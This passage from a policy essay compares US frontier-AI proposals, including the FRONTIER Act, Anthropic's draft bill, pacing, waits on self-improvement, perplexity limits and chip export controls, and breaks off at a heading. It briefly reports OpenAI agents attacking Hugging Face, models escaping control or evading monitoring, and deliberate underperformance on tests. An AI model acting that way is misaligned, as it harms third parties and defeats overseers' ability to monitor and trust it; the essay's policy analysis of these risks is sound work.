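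Developers can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Until a final order exists, they can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary took a model down for 45 days and then let the order lapse, a court might never rule on whether the facts justified it. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, but the developer could still lose customers to competitors during the first 45 days.

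The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June directive on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, so the clause would give them some incentive to avoid citing catastrophic risk.

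*Congress moves at tech pace*, a generally favourable analysis of the bill from the Canary Institute, found several gaps in it. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on a warning. Licensed evaluators must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, have to retain them. The bill appropriates no money for the new office that would run the system. The analysis also criticises the office's lack of subpoena power, though the bill does let the office order extra assessments of the largest developers and read the unredacted results.

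The compute threshold may be a larger gap. The emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, as Anthropic acknowledges in its framework. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. For a dangerous model below the threshold, officials would again have to rely on export controls and phone calls.

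### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft is structured much like the FRONTIER Act and uses nearly the same threshold of harm. The important differences are who decides whether to block or reverse a release and how much proof they need.

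| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control |
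| Timing | A present or impending risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk |
| Evaluator's warning | Within 72 hours of determining that the risk is imminent | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Who can order a block | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Role of the court | Reviews a final order and defers to the Secretary unless the order is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question without deference to Commerce or the evaluator |
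| Other federal bodies | Cannot block a model on the same ground | Cannot suspend a model |
| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and licenses evaluators | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both include a 72-hour reporting deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who discovers a danger halfway through a two-month assessment would have to report it within 72 hours of the discovery, but under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, the 72 hours would not start until the assessment was finished.

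The October draft is also narrower than Anthropic's own June framework, which allowed a remedy for a "significant" risk or for a missing or inadequate evaluation. Under the draft, only an imminent risk could justify a block. A company that refused to let its evaluator see a model might face a penalty, but the government could not block the model for that reason alone.

Both bills also use a fixed threshold for severity, which takes little account of probability. A 95% chance of a cyberattack that does $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $855 million but falls below the threshold. A 5% chance of a $20 billion attack has an expected cost of $1 billion and exceeds the threshold, but a judge might not call the attack imminent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did far too little damage to meet either bill's threshold. To block them, the government would have to base its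 case on what a similar swarm could do next.

### The backlash and the replies

Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, whatever the evaluator had found. The judge would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

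Calvin's objection is fair but probably not decisive. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to overlook them. The instruction would matter more in close cases, where the evidence of danger is weak and the developer's lost revenue is easy to calculate, and most early cases would probably be close.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. He explains the rest as Anthropic protecting itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't make the worry about abuse wrong.

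Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's first full reply. He wrote that a power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said that the threshold of harm came from Californian law and that it was probably time to revisit it, and that the company would revise the language on state law. He also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that the draft explicitly barred any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, unless the prohibition applied only to blocks on the draft's own grounds.

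In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. Cimino had compared the draft to emergency procedures for workplace safety and chemical risks. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. He adds that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

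Courts are not necessarily too slow, since a judge can act within hours if the law allows a temporary order on limited evidence. The problem with Anthropic's draft is that it combines a decision by a judge with a requirement of imminence, no deference to anyone's expertise, and an instruction to consider the developer's losses.

On 7 December Amodei gave a different account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond the task, and that he had not read the text. A fuller account in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) adds that he accepted responsibility and said the document was not even a first draft of a real bill. In October, however, the company's spokesperson had called the document's contents "sensible policies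 we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic may have supported the ideas but not the wording, though a congressional office that had received the text could not have known that.

### What the other developers would do

Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal is still the closest any of these companies has come to proposing a system like aircraft certification. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it releases a model, so the model stays unreleased while the regulator delays or has doubts. This makes licensing the strongest protection against a model whose dangers nobody has measured properly, but also the most damaging option if the regulator is slow or too cautious. In its December 2026 plan, Microsoft asks only for a power to halt or delay releases.

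Google proposes an industry-funded regulator, FARO, under federal supervision. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that the model met the relevant standards. Industry fees could pay for specialists whom a government agency could not afford, and a standards body can revise its rules faster than Congress can, which answers one of the main complaints about Anthropic's draft. But the developer would judge its own model, and FARO's first audits, which would be purely procedural, might not catch an honest mistake in the certification.

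Under Meta's alternative, officials would receive partly trained models, along with help from the company's technical staff. They would learn about a new capability earlier than they would from a test just before release, and could use the extra time to warn hospitals or repair government systems. But they could not delay the model. They could also misjudge what the finished model can do, since later training may add the skills that matter.

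The obvious compromise is to combine Meta's early access with a power to act on what it reveals. Zuckerberg objects to that power, and OpenAI has not clearly accepted it either, since its blueprint leaves the final decision with the developer and its September request for "gates" is ambiguous.

### One uncertain model under each scheme

Suppose one of the five largest developers has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in three weeks. In tests, the model sometimes breaks into the software that controls power stations. The company's safeguards block most requests to do this. Outside evaluators put the chance that someone will use the model for a billion-dollar attack within a year at between 1% and 10%, and nobody knows of anyone preparing such an attack.

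| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government practice in 2026 | Commerce and White House officials | No public standard | Within a day, if they choose | No public procedure |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A finding of significant risk by the developer or evaluator | At once if the law allows provisional remedies; otherwise as fast as the court | Fast judicial review |
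| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Commerce's own case that the risk is imminent | After a petition and a ruling | To a higher court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | At once | A hearing within weeks; a court after the final order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI's tests and recommendations | By CAISI's deadline | Not needed, since CAISI cannot block |
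| Google's FARO | The developer, in the first instance | Its own certificate | Before release | Depends on FARO's powers |
| Meta's proposal | The developer | Officials may have tested earlier versions | No delay | Not needed |
| Microsoft's 2023 licensing | A new regulator | Whatever the licence requires | No release until it agrees | Depends on the statute |

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably be released on time, because a judge would have to weigh a low, disputed risk and no known plot against a large and certain loss to the company. Under the framework, the outcome would depend on whether the evaluator called the risk "significant". OpenAI's and Meta's schemes would give officials useful warning but leave them to persuade the company. Google's would do the same unless FARO could refuse a certificate.

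The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model, or allow only power companies and security researchers to use it while the evaluators did more tests. If the developer applied for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order could extend the restriction to a total of 135 days before anyone had to renew it. A judge might not examine the evidence until well into the second month.

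A short, partial restriction seems right for evidence this uncertain. A month's delay costs the developer money, which is a smaller harm than the deaths an attack on the power grid could cause. But 40 days is too long to leave such a decision with one political appointee. Anthropic's framework is better on this point than its draft bill, because under the framework a restriction takes effect immediately and expires unless a court upholds it. If Congress set the expiry at one or two weeks, it could combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with an early check on abuse.

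None of these powers could fully reverse the release of an open-weight model. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions and bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with the developer to evade it, but it would not bind anyone else who had already downloaded a copy. The government therefore has to act before such a model is released, yet Microsoft's December plan would exempt open-weight models from the power to block.

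## Proposals to slow frontier development

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Unlike the power to block a release, which applies to one model at a time after someone has found a danger in it, pacing applies whether or not any particular model has failed a test. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed pacing in the second half of 2026, but they disagree about how to measure it.

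A pause would stop development until someone decided to restart it. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, lets training and research continue, but slowly enough for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve. He considers a pause a blunder, because progress could resume later under worse conditions. He also distinguishes pacing from safety regulation. A government could require strict tests without limiting speed, or it could slow all developers, without requiring tests, to give network defenders and legislators time to react.

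Pacing also applies to unreleased models, which rules on releases would miss. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one was a research prototype that the company said it never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but only once a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

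Leicht describes three ways to slow development. Input limits restrict a resource such as computing power. Safety gates forbid further development until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He would use all three in sequence.

### The employees' petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

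*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the total soon reached 1,224 and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

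Mowshowitz also quotes a slightly later count that compares the signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

Several senior leaders signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies. OpenAI made its endorsement conditional, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Meta's chief scientist signed weeks before Zuckerberg published his objection to any policy that slows American releases.

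Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticized the petition for "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was right because it let people with very different estimates of the danger sign the same text. The petition is good evidence that many people who work with unreleased models are worried about the speed of progress, but weaker evidence of what they would give up, since signing it committed them to nothing.

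### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that the slowdown should start now. His argument has four main premises.

The first claim is that AI began to advance much faster in about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The acceleration has some outside support. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic that autumn put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at about twofold, though METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. The cause is harder to establish. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, cites Anthropic's figures that its typical engineer produced eight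 times as much code a day as two years earlier and that AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. But code is only one part of research, and more code does not mean proportionally better models.

Second, he argues that current alignment methods would not be good enough for much more capable systems. He cites the Hugging Face attack, and thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so every developer should act as if the attack had been its own failure. This premise doesn't depend on the first, since capable misaligned agents would be dangerous however slowly they arrived.

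The third premise is that companies could now make good use of extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning far more capable ones. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to understand, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

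The last premise is that companies can slow down together without giving up their commercial position or the American lead. He proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Those in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He admits that the second step is legally difficult. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need the government's help.

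People who want a longer slowdown mainly dispute the third premise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international deal. Amodei responds to this general view in his November essay, where he argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. If it is wrong, slowing down for a year or two only postpones the danger.

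### A speed limit on self-improvement

Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, describes the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the pacing debate. An outright ban would be hard to write because self-improvement comes in degrees. Developers have used models for years to filter data and make chips work more efficiently. The extreme case, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, is a model that builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

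The fourth principle in his November outline for legislation would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

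The rule delays a feedback loop but does not stop research, since people can keep using the previous model during the wait. Its effect depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company produces one a year, a 90-day wait still leaves nine months to use the newest model in developing its successor. If AI research accelerates until a new model appears every 30 days, each model could contribute only to its fourth successor and later ones. The limit gets stricter as self-improvement speeds up, which is sensible.

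Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect of a wait, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A permanent 14-day wait delayed the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and the model describes a process that nobody has yet observed.

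To enforce the rule, an agency would need to know whether a new model was significantly more capable than the last, when its training finished, and what work the model did during the wait. The agency could establish the last two mostly from records. In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could compare its logs with what its researchers tell them. They would also need the right to report what they found, and Anthropic's redactions show that evaluators do not always have that right in full.

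A determined company could still get round the rule. It could improve a model in many small steps, none of them "significant", which is why Lifland's assumption about incremental improvements matters so much. It could keep a model officially in training while using an early version for research. It could also describe capability research as safety research, which Anthropic's voluntary version of the wait allows. This description would often be honest, because a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. An evaluator could catch a false date fairly easily, but would have to judge whether an experiment was really for safety.

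### Thresholds for the whole frontier

Under Amodei's fifth principle, the law would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model that crossed one unless its safety and security had improved to match. In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate. It differs from the power to block a release because companies would know the thresholds beforehand and every frontier developer would face the same ones.

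The thresholds would work alongside mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block internal training and deployment, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A capability threshold would be hard to write, and a standard for how much safer a company must become in return would be even harder, since nobody has a reliable way to measure alignment.

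Lifland favors a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which he calls more promising than thresholds that depend on a company's safety case. A cap requires no agreement about how safe a model is, but it slows harmless research and makes no exception for a company that has solved its safety problems.

### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI has been trying to automate AI research, which it says may have to be slowed. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of building an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 the company reported that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). This does not mean that research had become four times as fast,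 because a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a scientist's.

At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown. He expected models to be able to improve themselves soon without human intervention and urged "extreme caution", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Altman responded favourably to Amodei's essay a few days later, as did Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Agreeing on a method was harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult pacing is.

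When OpenAI supported the petition in July, it looked to the US government to lead the work. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, wanted to start with more domestic transparency about training and internal use, and to build the capacity for international agreements that each side could verify.

The most specific plan from OpenAI came on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposes "common limits" that every developer would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and later limits would follow the first. This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Pachocki describes an industry standard, whereas Amodei wants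 a law.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

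OpenAI measures this on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

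The score may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures and finds that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki names would take about three years at the older rate and five or six months at the newer one. The newer trend covers less than a year and may not last, but a standard that takes two years to negotiate could easily arrive too late.

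### Which measure to use

A limit based on perplexity is hard for companies to share because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 125, its average is 0.64, and it can appear to have crossed a limit that the first has not reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

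On 4 December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

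The figures that oaoage reproduces support the first point strongly. They compare loss with AECI, an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 |
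| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Pachocki would presumably answer that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that really new abilities come from better prediction. He may be right about where abilities originate, but a safety limit has to deal with what a model can do once its developer has harnessed them.

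Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. An index of overall capability can combine the results of many tests, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. Such an index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but its quality depends on its tests, which become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators found the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could also prepare its model poorly for the tests.

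Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes examining the research process as well as the models. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help an evaluator notice self-improvement before it produced a new model, but they come from inside the company, so someone else has to check them.

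Compute alone is a worse measure of progress than any of these. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from using more of it. A company that learns to train with half the compute can build a better model without using more compute, and a regulator that tracked only compute would miss the improvement. Limiting compute can still slow development, since a company with less of it can run fewer experiments.

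| Proposal | What someone has to measure | Who would hold companies to it | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Gains in capability; what the new model does during the wait | A qualified agency, with embedded evaluators | Many small improvements |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Capability, safety and security | The government, through its power to block | Poor performance on purpose in tests |
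| Common limits (Pachocki) | Perplexity and other measures; progress in monitoring | The developers, under an industry standard | More reinforcement learning, unless the other measures catch it |
| Cap on research compute (Lifland) | Computing power spent on AI research | Whoever the law put in charge of the meters | Research disguised as ordinary use of a model |

### Objections and replies

Critics have doubted since the summer that anyone could enforce a slowdown. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for one, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles, but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. CFR thought the company had understated "the extraordinary barriers to controlling" the technology. The comparison with missiles isn't encouraging, because inspectors can't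 count ideas for a better algorithm the way they count missiles. Leicht adds that limits on inputs are fairly easy to game. An AI agent doing research runs on the same chips as one serving a customer.

The best reply is that a domestic rule would have to cover only a few companies, all of which need enormous data centres and employ thousands of people who might report a violation. A rule can slow companies down even if they sometimes bend it. This argument is weaker across borders, where evaluators may have no access.

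The suspicion that pacing would entrench the leaders is reasonable too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing it. Karpf accepts that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes but asks why the industry should police itself. An agreement among the current leaders could protect them, especially if they chose the metric used to set the limit. For instance, a naive perplexity limit would constrain Anthropic before OpenAI, so both companies have an interest in which metric is chosen.

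Because Amodei's principles would apply only at or near the frontier, a smaller rival could keep catching up while the leaders waited. A capability threshold would hold back the company that reached it first. Provided an agency rather than the leaders sets the terms, this should worry the leaders' shareholders more than their competitors. Karpf's argument is therefore a good reason to reject a private agreement, but not a law.

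Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work continues with the older model. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step, and Lifland considers them useful practice. The wait required by law would be longer, and the agency could extend it. But if Lifland's modelling is roughly right, even a 90-day wait would gain only months, while by Amodei's own argument a year or two is needed. His speed limit would not provide that much time unless the agency lengthens the wait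 a great deal or the thresholds cause most of the delay.

Others see no need to slow down. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September proposal, and that Washington called it a hoax. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June warning was "a genuine call to slow down". A company's sincerity has little bearing on whether its warning is true. A more serious objection is that delay would hold back medical progress, and Amodei's own experience supports it. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, slowing it by a year would lead to many preventable deaths. Delay is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is substantial and the extra time really reduces it.

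People who are unsure about that can still support the petition, since developing the tools does not oblige anyone to use them. Leicht expects politicians to want a slowdown eventually, whether because of self-improvement or repeated harmful incidents. If nobody has worked out a careful method by then, he thinks politicians will use a crude one, such as closing one or two laboratories or banning new models.

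## Policies meant to keep democracies ahead in AI

A slowdown is easier to defend if no rival is about to overtake the companies that slow down. Amodei's plan for pacing relies on an American lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI both ask governments to help maintain that lead. Both companies describe the aim as leadership by democracies, though most of their requests concern only the United States and China.

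The case for keeping democracies ahead in AI includes the claims that they should build the most capable models and that they should use AI more widely than authoritarian states do. The second claim rests on the idea that a model gives a country little advantage until its companies and agencies use it. Anthropic, which also gains sales from wider use, makes this point on its policy page and lists its own contributions, including access to Claude for all three branches of the US government, formal agreements with Britain and Australia, and a pilot assistant for the British government's website.

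The third claim is that democracies should write the rules. Anthropic expects this to follow from the first claim, because the political systems in which companies build the best models will shape the norms for everyone. That link is not very reliable. The United States builds most frontier models but has few federal rules for them, while the European Union builds few but has a code of practice that Anthropic takes part in.

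The aims can also conflict. If the United States blocks chip sales to a country, it protects its lead in building models, but that country may then buy Chinese systems and adopt Chinese standards.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes the fullest case for a long American lead in *2028*, a paper published in May 2026. The paper assumes that transformative AI, which the company likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, will have arrived by 2028, and describes two ways the world might look.

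In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, curbed the copying of American models and promoted American AI abroad. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American systems, and the United States uses its advantage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Its military hackers have got into critical infrastructure in most countries, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the developing world.

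The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese developers back, since Anthropic grants that they have talent, energy and data. The second is that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The third is that China will not make enough chips of its own. The fourth is that closing the loopholes would be enough to extend the lead to at least a year.

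The third assumption has the best support. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, and a separate estimate that stronger controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The last assumption is much more demanding. Suppose the gap was six months when the paper came out, and the target date is mid-2028, about 25 months later. For the gap to reach 12 months by then, Chinese developers would have to advance at about three quarters of the American pace throughout, which is believable. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to advance at little more than a quarter of the American pace, which means Chinese progress would have to come close to stopping almost immediately.

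*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of religious dogmatism, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The accusation is harsh, because Anthropic's paper does reply to the worry that controls will push China to innovate. But the paper's two scenarios differ in nearly every respect, so they can't show how much any single policy contributes. The paper also omits a scenario in which Washington does everything Anthropic asks and China catches up anyway.

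### How the export controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 by requiring exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on these and on their maintenance. China also struggles to mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

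Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The administration in office decides how strict export controls are, and days later President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

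Chinese developers have also found ways round the export controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips was simpler and legal, because the law covered their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia on chips they could not have imported.

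BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this rental market. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

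The rule makes three other changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.
- Factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies fall under the controls. Designers in restricted countries now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.
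- BIS formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on chip exports that it never enforced.

The rule targets businesses like Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). How many such businesses it stops will depend partly on what counts as "significant", a word that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts in quotation marks. A Chinese company could try to spread its work across several providers and stay below the threshold at each. The licence requirement also applies to shipments, so it should be easier to enforce against new chips than against those already installed.

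### The gap between American and Chinese models

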